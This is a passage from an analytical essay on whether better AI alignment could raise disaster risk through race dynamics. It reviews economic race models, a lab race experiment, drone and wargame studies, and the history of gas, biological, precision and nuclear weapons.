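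If both firms race, their profits grow by about *a* − *b*, or 4%, per period as long as no disaster occurs. The expected value of these profits to each firm is 1/(*r* − *a* + *b* + *h*). If both pace, their profits grow half as fast, but with no risk of disaster, and are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)), or about 33, to each firm.

If racing carries a 1% chance of disaster each period, it is worth 50, so both firms prefer it to pacing. Over 20 periods, such a race has an 18% chance of ending in disaster, while pacing has none. If the chance is 4% each period, racing is worth only 20, and both firms prefer pacing.

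These figures compare the firms' payoffs when they act alike. An equilibrium also requires that no firm can gain by acting alone. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs for this. When the hazard is constant, the cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, or 2% and 5% here.

Below 2%, firms that start tied cannot sustain permanent pacing. Either firm could start racing, and since its rival can at best keep level, it would earn at least the 50 that joint racing brings. Above 5%, racing is so dangerous that a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed.

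Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves. At a hazard of 4%, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement gives up an arrangement worth 33 for a race worth 20, so it has reason to keep pacing. But if its rival will race regardless, holding back by one unit of capability costs the firm about 10% of its profits and avoids only two periods of danger, or about 8% in risk, so it races too. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

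Even then, pacing depends on safety not having fallen too far behind. If both firms are already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for it to catch up, earning flat profits while the danger from their existing systems continues. With the numbers above and a hazard of 4%, waiting is worthwhile only if the firms are less than about five units above the threshold, which would mean a pause of about ten periods. Beyond that, they do better to keep racing. If only one firm is above the threshold, pacing requires it to wait while the other catches up at full speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern of haste among followers, with participants who were behind making more unsafe choices.

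### Two kinds of alignment success

In this model, "better alignment" could mean a lower hazard for firms above the threshold, or faster safety progress, which makes the threshold rise faster. Fudenberg and Koh show that a lower hazard favours racing and faster safety progress favours pacing. The table shows the effect in the example of lowering the hazard from 4% to 1%, and of raising the threshold's speed from 0.5 to 0.8.

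| | Threshold speed 0.5 | Threshold speed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard 4% | Racing or pacing (worth 20 and 33) | Pacing only (20 and 56) |
| Hazard 1% | Racing only (50 and 33) | Racing or pacing (50 and 56) |

Suppose researchers find a technique that makes AI a quarter as dangerous when it has outrun safety research, but does not speed up that research. The firms move from the top left of the table to the bottom left, where they race and the chance of disaster over 20 periods is 18%. That chance was zero if they were pacing before and 55% if they were already racing, so the technique can do either harm or a great deal of good.

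Developers have so far accepted no binding limit on their speed, so the fall from 55% to 18% looks closer to the present situation. But with the technique, a pacing agreement that had been possible at the higher hazard would no longer hold. To keep the firms' incentives unchanged, the threshold's speed would have to rise to about 0.88 at the same time.

It is often unclear which kind of success a piece of research represents. A method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts or ignoring instructions makes the current product less hazardous, while a way of checking whether a much stronger future system is safe raises the threshold. The market pays more readily for the first than for the second. Nielsen and Wei Dai pointed to this difference without using mathematics.

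Two assumptions affect how seriously to take the racing result. First, Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profits. If firms also cared about the people who would be harmed, they would pace at hazards where purely selfish firms race. Second, firms cannot change how fast the threshold rises. A company that responded to a lower hazard by spending more on safety research could also make the threshold rise faster, moving diagonally across the table.

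### Seeing and trusting a rival

A pacing arrangement also requires each firm to know what the other is doing. AI companies use their strongest systems internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in secret for a while. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. In the earlier example, with a hazard of 4%, the longest tolerable delay is about 29 periods. With a hazard of 2.5% it is less than six, and at 2% no delay is tolerable. Pacing therefore needs faster inspection as AI becomes less hazardous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

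The same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), had examined monitoring and trust more closely two months earlier in *Racing to Ruin*. They assume that each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and that the danger comes from developing AI, so it ends when the more advanced firm stops. In one of their examples, firms that can immediately see each other's decisions continue as long as further progress raises their own profits at a faster rate than the hazard, and then stop.

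Under this rule, better alignment can raise the total risk of disaster through risk compensation. Suppose progress raises a firm's profits at 10% a period, and the hazard starts at 5% and grows at 10% a period. The firms stop after about seven periods, when the hazard reaches 10%, and by then they have run a 39% risk of disaster. Now suppose better alignment halves the hazard at every level of capability. The firms continue until the hazard again reaches 10%, after about 14 periods, and by then they have run a 53% risk. Better alignment postpones the danger, cutting the risk over the first seven periods from 39% to 22%, but the total risk rises because the firms go further. In this example, a firm without a rival would go just as far, so competition does not cause the increase.

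Total risk can therefore increase without the special conditions that Modeling Cooperation described, but only under a different strong assumption. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the hazard never falls as capability grows, and in this example it rises without limit. In this model, nobody can make AI permanently safe, and each safety improvement only delays the point at which AI becomes too dangerous to continue developing. The result would not follow if alignment research could solve the problem permanently, or if firms ran out of profitable improvements first.

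Stopping first is risky when firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until the other firm notices and stops too. If the delay is long enough, the firms can get stuck in a race that neither has reason to leave and that ends in certain disaster.

For a similar reason, rivals need more trust in each other to stop racing when the technology is safer. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm fears its rival may be the kind that never stops. In an extremely dangerous race, where a disaster would come after one period on average and news takes two periods to arrive, a firm will stop first if it believes there is at least a 17% chance that the rival would follow. This threshold is low because continuing is so likely to be fatal. If the hazard is 40% lower, the necessary chance rises to 38% under their formulas.

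Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder. Two firms might plan to stop on the same day, but if each can quickly find out whether the other has stopped, both are tempted to wait and see. In one example, with trust at about 8%, a plan to stop together works if news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average. It fails if news is somewhat faster, and cooperation becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.6 periods, because a firm then loses little by stopping first.

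Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase risk, but for a different reason. Their teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to judge how cautious they can be and still compete. Firms that can observe and respond to each other's conduct over time can gain from restraint. This difference matters for policy because publishing benchmark scores mostly reveals who is ahead, while inspecting data centres would reveal who has slowed down.

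### How much of the safety gain a race gives back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three laboratories from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin all three, but each considers only the hazard from its own work, which is a third of the total, multiplied by how much its own speed adds to that hazard.

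When the laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8%. The rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, but the supply of computing power doubles every six months, which eventually makes up for the small share. The extra time lets safety knowledge build up before AI reaches its most dangerous stages.

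The racing figures of 18 months and 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusts the model so that racing laboratories behave that way, then uses it to estimate how far the laboratories would slow down if they acted together. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe under racing, the common rule reduces that chance to 3.8%, so the benefit of coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

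Fear also restrains laboratories less when the assumed risk is lower. If arriving early didn't improve a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, laboratories facing a 75% risk at full speed would use 0.33% of their computing power for capability research. At a 25% risk, they would use 5.2%. Below about 12%, they would use more than half even with no prize to compete for, because each ignores most of the harm to the others and prefers to have its profits sooner. These figures quantify the deployment brake, but each describes a separate hypothetical world, not a stage in one world where alignment gradually improves.

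A better test of alignment progress is to raise only the productivity of safety research. In Gan's model, raising it by 25% would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept racing at the same speed. But they respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, up to a doubling, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

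Forcing every laboratory to spend more on safety has a similar effect. If each must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the rest of the budget moves towards speed and racing risk falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety spending would reduce the risk to 4.1%. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. For these reasons, Gan does not expect the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, to slow the race.

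Gan's result resembles the seatbelt case, in which people use up some of the added safety but remain safer overall. In Gan's model, unlike in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, laboratories each choose one research share and keep to it. They cannot watch each other and respond, so they have no tacit restraint that a lower hazard could destroy. The argument that better alignment causes a net increase in accidents therefore depends on laboratories having some restraint to lose, or on a technology that becomes more dangerous without limit. If laboratories are already racing and cannot reach an agreement, these models mostly suggest that better alignment reduces accident risk, but by less than an engineer would expect.

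### Nobody misuses AI in these models

In the models discussed so far, every disaster is an accident that hurts all competitors. Gan says that the hazard stands for misalignment. None of these models includes a developer who uses a working AI to seize power, or a customer who uses one to make a weapon. When alignment succeeds, the winner collects the prize and the danger is over. The models can therefore support the behavioural effect, in which safer AI makes people less careful, but they don't cover the enabling effect, in which controllable AI makes harmful plans feasible.

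The omission changes which policies look attractive. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and that with enough competitors, firms will race even when they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. It concludes that consolidation can sometimes help. Jensen and colleagues calculate that a government could make a disaster as unlikely as it liked by subsidising a single developer until nobody else could compete. Each proposal would put powerful AI in fewer hands, which is good for preventing accidents, but someone worried about coups might consider a single subsidised developer with obedient AI the worst possible arrangement.

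Gan finds that full openness would also end the race. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, but attackers could also read the discoveries.

Suppose the worked example also includes a 0.5% chance each period that somebody uses AI to cause a catastrophe, whether the firms race or pace. This makes both options less valuable but does not change the cutoffs between them, so firms that were pacing would keep pacing. However, their chance of catastrophe over 20 periods would rise from zero to about 10%. Assuming a constant risk of misuse is probably too simple, since racing firms would have twice the capability of pacing firms after 20 periods. If more capable AI is easier to misuse, slowing the race would also reduce the risk of misuse, which fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view that race dynamics make every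 kind of risk worse.

In the same example, if the firms race either way, an alignment technique that cuts the accident hazard from 4% to 1% per period does net harm only if it raises the misuse hazard by more than 3 percentage points. None of the models includes a way to estimate that increase.

The enmity term in *Racing to the Precipice* is the closest any of these models comes to accounting for who controls AI. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, but alignment might increase it, because a government may fear a rival's AI more if it reliably carries out the rival's orders. In the two-team example with *μ* = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of an accident from zero to 50%. Fear of what a rival might do with aligned AI could therefore make teams careless about their own, unless alignment also made precautions so easy that skipping them gained almost nothing. In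 the example, at an enmity of 1, *μ* would have to double from 1 to 2 to keep both teams taking full precautions.

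## Experiments on risk, rivalry and the use of force

In economists' race models, firms weigh danger against profit without error. Real people might ignore a change in risk, overreact to it, or care more about what their rival has just done. To see how people behave, some researchers have had volunteers play a game that simulates an AI race. Others have asked officers, officials and the public how readily they would use force if a machine replaced the pilot.

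### An AI race for a £2 prize

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed the choices of the 338 who remained after dropouts and failed comprehension tests. Each participant played one race against one other person, and both acted as companies developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

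Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings from the race. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a risk of 5%, 30% or 45%.

Players facing the lowest maximum risk chose Unsafe slightly more often than the others, as we would expect if safer technology makes people more reckless. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

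Even this modest difference is uncertain. Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups, which behaved alike. They added the 10% group later because players had not behaved as their original model predicted. The difference between the 10% group and the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that accounts for the pairing of players and for their sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. In the 10% group, 69% of players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

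Taken at face value, the extra recklessness offset only about 3% of the added safety. At the 60% maximum, a winner who played like the average player faced a setback risk of about 33%. Cutting the maximum to 10% would have lowered that risk to 5.6% if behaviour had stayed the same, but the actual figure was 6.4%. In Gan's model, the laboratories' response offset between a quarter and a third of the safety gain.

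The prize may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe for all nine rounds, they tie and each earns 59 units. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even where the maximum risk was 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units. Some unsafe play was therefore tempting in every group.

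Players responded more clearly to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. Part of this difference may come from pairs who were reckless throughout. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the main analysis. They were only 1.3 times as high in an analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, and that result was just short of statistical significance.

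The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But after a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern if anything reversed. Trailing players also had a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Under the rules, losers could not suffer a setback, so anyone who expected to lose could collect the higher Unsafe payments at no risk, whereas a real AI company that is behind can still have an accident.

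Domingos and Han say they found the effects of rivalry in exploratory analyses, which they had not planned before collecting the data. They had planned to test whether people who like gambling take more risks in the race, but found no sign of this.

The stakes were also tiny. The bonus for the whole experiment was at most £5, the average race lasted fewer than ten rounds, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. No participant saw the technology become safer partway through, so the experiment compares different people at different levels of risk and cannot show whether anyone grows careless as risk falls. Given these limits, it gives little support to the idea that lower risk makes competitors much more reckless, and somewhat more to the idea that one reckless competitor makes others reckless too.

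### Do drones make people readier to use force?

Fear of losing soldiers can hold a government back from war, much as fear of unreliable AI can hold back a company. Armed drones remove the danger to the pilot, so experiments about their use can test what happens when this kind of restraint is removed.

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, showed more than 3,000 Americans a mock news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The story had 12 versions, combining three kinds of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with four aims, such as fighting terrorists or stopping mass killings. People supported drone attacks more than ground attacks whatever the aim. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the aim was to stop mass killings. The difference in support between drone and ground attacks was modest, about the same as the difference between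 men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that using drones could win majority support for a war when the public is closely divided, but would rarely do so when the war is unpopular.

Even that modest effect may be partly an artefact, because readers who learn that the government has chosen drones may infer something about the mission, such as that it would be especially dangerous for troops. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) repeated the study in three new experiments that led people to believe the weather had dictated the choice of weapon. Support for drone strikes and for ground troops no longer differed. This finding deserves considerable weight because Walsh also worked on the original study and was correcting his own result.

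The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described a planned air strike to 2,148 Americans and asked whether they preferred crewed aircraft, uncrewed aircraft, either or no strike. According to its report, *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), 58% chose uncrewed aircraft when the enemy had strong air defences, compared with 23% when it had none. The share who wanted no strike did not change significantly. Danger to pilots therefore affected which aircraft people wanted more than whether they wanted a strike. More people might have opposed the dangerous strike if drones had not been an option, but the survey did not test this.

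In the same survey, people tended to reject strikes by either kind of aircraft when the target mattered little to national security, which is evidence against the fear that people will approve pointless attacks once no pilot is at risk. When civilians were nearby, more people chose crewed aircraft (25%) than uncrewed (16%). Overall, CNAS estimates that a preference for drones might raise approval of air strikes by only 10–15 percent.

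Survey experiments don't test the presidents who decide on strikes, and researchers can't assign weapons to presidents at random. Macdonald and Schneider (2017) instead estimated how willing George W. Bush and Barack Obama were to take risks during the war in Afghanistan, using a method that scores the verbs in a leader's statements (*Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*). In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, they explain that Obama was more averse to risk and relied heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to send crewed aircraft. This fits the idea that a safer weapon appeals most to leaders who would otherwise be held back by danger. But the comparison covers only two presidents, and drone technology also matured between their terms.

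All this evidence has a more basic limitation as a guide to AI. A drone protects its operator but is not necessarily more obedient than a piloted aircraft, since a trained officer normally carries out the order in both cases. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) distinguishes between whether military AI takes part in killing and how much of the decision people hand over to it, and the drone experiments vary neither. Walsh and Schulzke add that more autonomous drones could not make pilots any safer, because the pilots are already far from the battlefield. If so, better alignment would not make the public more willing to go to war by saving pilots' lives, but it could still make war easier in other ways, such as by reducing the number of operators a government needs.

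### More incursions, milder reprisals

A weapon that makes the first move easier might still make a crisis less dangerous. A second CNAS survey asked about three moments in a territorial dispute: sending an aircraft into the disputed area, shooting down an enemy aircraft there, and retaliating after losing one. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* gives these results for 259 members of the American public:

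| Share who approved | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the aircraft, with a 50% chance of losing it | about 52% | about 42% |
| Shooting down the enemy's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Retaliating after losing one's own | 23% | 64% |

As a rough illustration, if these shares were the chances that a government would take each step, it would send a drone and have it shot down 37% of the time, against 19% for a crewed aircraft. But the dispute would reach retaliation only 9% of the time with drones, against 12% with crewed aircraft. A group of 656 people recruited for their expertise gave broadly similar answers. Among 263 Indians, drones also raised support for sending an aircraft, but the other two differences were not statistically significant, and many more respondents wanted to retaliate even for a lost drone. The calming effect of drones may therefore depend on the country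 and its history.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, examined the last step more closely. Twenty-eight people with military experience were split into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a US commander after a fictional country's missile had brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a drone in four teams' scenario and a crewed plane with four people aboard in the other three teams' scenario.

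None of the four drone teams proposed a military strike, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. The drone teams preferred protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one officer summed up his team's mood as "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were always going to propose a strike, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times.

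Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US officers using a similar scenario. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* describes a talk in which Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

That conclusion applies to a narrow case, because the players had lost an unarmed machine and their restraint depended on the lack of deaths. Nobody asked them how they would respond if an enemy drone had killed their own citizens. Controllable AI might produce the same restraint in a skirmish between machines, but there is no reason to expect it after a successful attack on people. Restraint would matter even less in a coup, where the attacker hopes to win before anyone can retaliate.

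### Does a more reliable system get more use?

A closer test of controllable AI would keep the danger to one's own side constant and change only how well the system works. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came close with a wargame for 214 national security experts in 48 teams. American forces faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told teams, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had a lot of training or only a little.

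Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This is direct evidence against a strong deployment brake, at least among people advising a president in a crisis. But if half the teams heard that the weapon was accurate, the comparison was between about 24 teams and 24 others, and would usually miss even a 20-percentage-point difference in the share that chose to use it. Accuracy is also only part of control. Commanders have long experience of planning around weapons that miss, but much less of planning around a weapon that pursues its own aims.

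Reliability did matter in a simpler task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. They changed them 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. In a comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries, the description of the testing also made almost no difference.

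So trained users may depend more on a system they believe has proved reliable, which is how the deployment brake should work. However, the cadets were deciding whether to believe advice, not whether to attack. Reliability can also weaken supervision. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people miss more of a machine's mistakes when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

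More trust in automated systems does not always lead to more use of force. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

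## Weapons history: did better control lead to more use?

Researchers can change one feature of a weapon at a time in an experiment, but no lives are at stake. Historical cases show what people decided during real wars, although many things changed at once in each case.

Control over a weapon can mean three things. Control over effects means the weapon hits what its user aims at and little else. Control over authorisation means only the right people can fire it. Control over consequences means using it does not harm the user through blowback, lost soldiers or retaliation. A user can have one kind of control without the others. An army that lays a minefield and leaves cannot control who steps on a mine, but runs little risk itself. Alignment would mainly give operators control over an AI's effects and over one consequence they have reason to fear, the AI turning on them.

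The total damage a weapon does depends on the harm from each use as well as how often people use it. Suppose an unguided bomb kills five bystanders on average and a guided one kills one. An air force that switched to guided bombs would have to drop more than five times as many to raise bystander deaths. Deaths among the intended targets would rise with a much smaller increase in bombing, which matters if the targets are a dictator's opponents.

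### Poison gas

Germany's first gas weapons barely worked. *Chemical Warfare in World War I* (Heller, 1984) recounts that in October 1914 German guns fired 3,000 shells of an irritant at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, who never noticed. In January 1915 the Germans fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimov, where the cold kept the liquid from vaporising. The German attack that followed failed with severe casualties.

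The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. By 10 March 1915 a German regiment had installed 168 tons near Ypres, but it had to wait more than a month to use it. When the troops opened the cylinders on 22 April, the cloud emptied about 7 km of the Allied line. The German infantry failed to exploit the gap, partly because they were wary of the gas. The wind could easily blow gas back on the troops who had released it, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013).

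The British first used chlorine gas at Loos on 25 September 1915, with about 140 tons in 5,100 cylinders. The engineers in charge of the cylinders warned that the wind was too weak and unpredictable, but General Hubert Gough overruled them. In some places the gas drifted back and caused more British casualties than German ones. On the southern part of the front it spread well, and the infantry took the first German trench within minutes.

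Both armies therefore used gas when it was least controllable. The danger to their own troops affected how they used it more than whether they did. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in 1917, stayed on the ground for days and would have injured troops advancing through it. So in March 1918 the Germans soaked one bulge in the British line with it and attacked on either side.

Gas use grew as control improved during the First World War. According to *Gas Warfare*, an article on 1914-1918-online, armies gradually developed methods that depended less on the wind, and artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas used in the war. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* adds that gas made up a growing share of the weapons used. This fits the argument about alignment, but there are other explanations. Chemical factories were expanding, each side was responding to the other, and armies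 had first turned to gas because they were short of ordinary ammunition and stuck in trenches.

Harm did not keep pace with use, because soldiers got better masks. After mustard gas was introduced, it caused about 90% of British gas casualties, but only about 2% of the people it injured died. For the whole war, *Trauma-toxicology* gives totals of about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million other casualties. That is about 1.4 tons per death.

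In the Second World War, better control of gas no longer led to more use. Armies could deliver gas by shell or from aircraft, and Germany had developed nerve agents. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States together stockpiled more than 230,000 tons of mustard gas. Yet neither side made significant use of gas on European battlefields.

Unreliability played some part in this. Legro (2000) notes that many of Germany's latest chemical agents were not in deliverable form when the war began. But he also mentions a growing shortage of raw materials, early victories with conventional weapons, and fear of Allied retaliation, at least within the German armed forces. Good masks had also reduced what an attacker could gain from using gas.

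Deterrence is consistent with where states did use gas around that time. Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies with little ability to retaliate with gas. However, according to an article published by the American Legion (2013), a US veterans' organisation, in scores of other wars a state with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none.

That restraint could reflect a moral norm. Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar compared the two explanations statistically and favoured the norm. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a reply to their study, finds that the study used inaccurate data and neglected alternatives, and describes the question as still open. A norm had certainly not been enough to prevent gas use in 1915. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* calls the attack at Ypres a clear violation of the Hague agreements, but Germany argued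 that they banned only gas projectiles and that cylinders were not projectiles.

Unreliability cannot be the main reason armies did not use gas in 1944, because gas was harder to control in 1915, when they did use it.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the danger of global epidemics. Few governments have so plainly given lack of control as a reason for giving up a weapon.

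The timing suggests that he had other reasons too. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. If unreliability had been the whole reason, the government could have stopped much earlier, when the weapons were worse. A review before the announcement had also concluded that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. With thousands of nuclear weapons, the country could do without biological ones, and it stood to gain if poorer countries lacked a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons.

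According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Soviet leaders, by contrast, approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, just before they signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight of its plants were ready to start making agents within a year of an order, with a combined output in the thousands of tons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme ever.

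Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that American deception had not affected the Soviet decision. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent had kept sending Moscow false messages that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Pathogens were no more predictable for the Soviet Union than for the United States, but the two governments drew opposite conclusions about them.

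Distance may have made the danger easier for Soviet planners to accept. Leitenberg found that their bombers could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. But Europe is close to Russia, and some of the research aimed to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which would have made an outbreak at home harder to treat.

There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union ever used its post-1971 arsenal in war. The programme's best-known victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Fear of uncontrollable effects may have discouraged the use of such weapons but not their production. That would be less reassuring for AI, because companies use AI systems internally before they release them.

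The end of the programme also complicates the claim in *The alignment trap* that friction between people restrains bad organisations, because in this case it kept one going. The Soviet military habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo, although Gorbachev knew that the programme existed and denied it to Western leaders. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials responsible. Obedient AI staff would have stopped when he told them to, but Leitenberg writes that the officials kept their posts and that, by American and British accounts, the work was still going on that September.

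### Precision bombs and armed drones

Bombing has become much more accurate. American writers on air power often repeat a calculation that bombers in the Second World War needed about 9,000 bombs to be confident of hitting one small building, and that by 1991 a single laser-guided bomb could do it. About 8% of the weapons that American-led forces dropped in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, compared with roughly a third in the Kosovo war of 1999 and 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

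The number of bombs dropped in each war fell, from more than 200,000 in 1991, when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, to about 29,000 in 2003, when a coalition overthrew Iraq's government. But accuracy may have made governments more willing to start bombing. In Kosovo, NATO bombed for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and killed about 500 civilians by Human Rights Watch's count. The alliance probably would not have held together through such a campaign with the less accurate bombs of 1944.

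But NATO also had more freedom to act in 1999, because the Soviet Union no longer existed. And inaccuracy had not kept the United States from bombing heavily in earlier years. Between 1965 and 1973 it dropped several million tons of mostly unguided bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, far more than the Allies had dropped on Germany.

Accurate weapons also allow a government to spare civilians, but they don't make it want to. American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and their commanders meant to burn the city. Part of the difference in civilian deaths between Tokyo and Kosovo therefore comes from a change of aims.

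Frequency of use and harm are easier to see with armed drones, whose operators could watch a target for hours before firing. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, compiled reports of American strikes in Pakistan, nearly all of them by drones. The yearly figures in the table are the Bureau's totals divided by about 4.6 years for George W. Bush, counting from the first strike in June 2004, and by eight years for Barack Obama.

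| | Bush | Obama |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 51 | 373 |
| Civilians killed | 167–332 | 257–634 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 3.3–6.5 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Civilians killed per year | 36–72 | 32–79 |

There were seven times as many strikes under Obama as under Bush, and each killed about a quarter as many civilians on average. The yearly civilian toll hardly changed. But one attack on a religious school in October 2006 killed about 80 people, and without it the yearly toll would have been clearly higher under Obama. The count relies on press and local reports from places journalists could rarely visit, so even the estimated ranges may be too narrow.

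Better control is only one possible reason for the increase. The United States also had more drones, more informants and a larger war across the border in Afghanistan. The later decline is harder to explain with technology. The Bureau counted 128 strikes in 2010 but three in 2016, when the drones were at least as good. By then the United States had fewer targets in Pakistan, fewer troops in Afghanistan and stricter rules for strikes. Together with the modest effects in the survey experiments, this suggests that drones made strikes easier to order, while politics and the number of targets determined how many were carried out.

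### Smaller nuclear weapons, and locks

Nuclear weapons with a low yield, or explosive power, could destroy a military target while killing fewer people nearby. Critics argue that this makes leaders more likely to use them. Defenders reply that an enemy might risk a small nuclear strike if it thought the United States could answer only with a huge one, so having small weapons makes nuclear war less likely. The Pentagon took the defenders' view in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, and the navy then armed submarines with a warhead of reportedly about 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

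Small nuclear weapons long predate this dispute. In 1961 the US Army began to deploy the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with a yield of about 20 tons of TNT that a few soldiers could fire from a tripod or a jeep. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon of any size in war since 1945.

The 70-year record of non-use counts against the idea that control over a weapon's effects is enough to bring it into use. An attacker who limits the blast by choosing a small yield still cannot limit the enemy's response. Revulsion at nuclear weapons may also have helped prevent their use, and accurate conventional bombs can now destroy many of the same targets. But the record does not rule out a moderate risk. If the chance of somebody using a small nuclear weapon had been 4% each year, there would still have been about a 1 in 17 chance of 70 years without any use.

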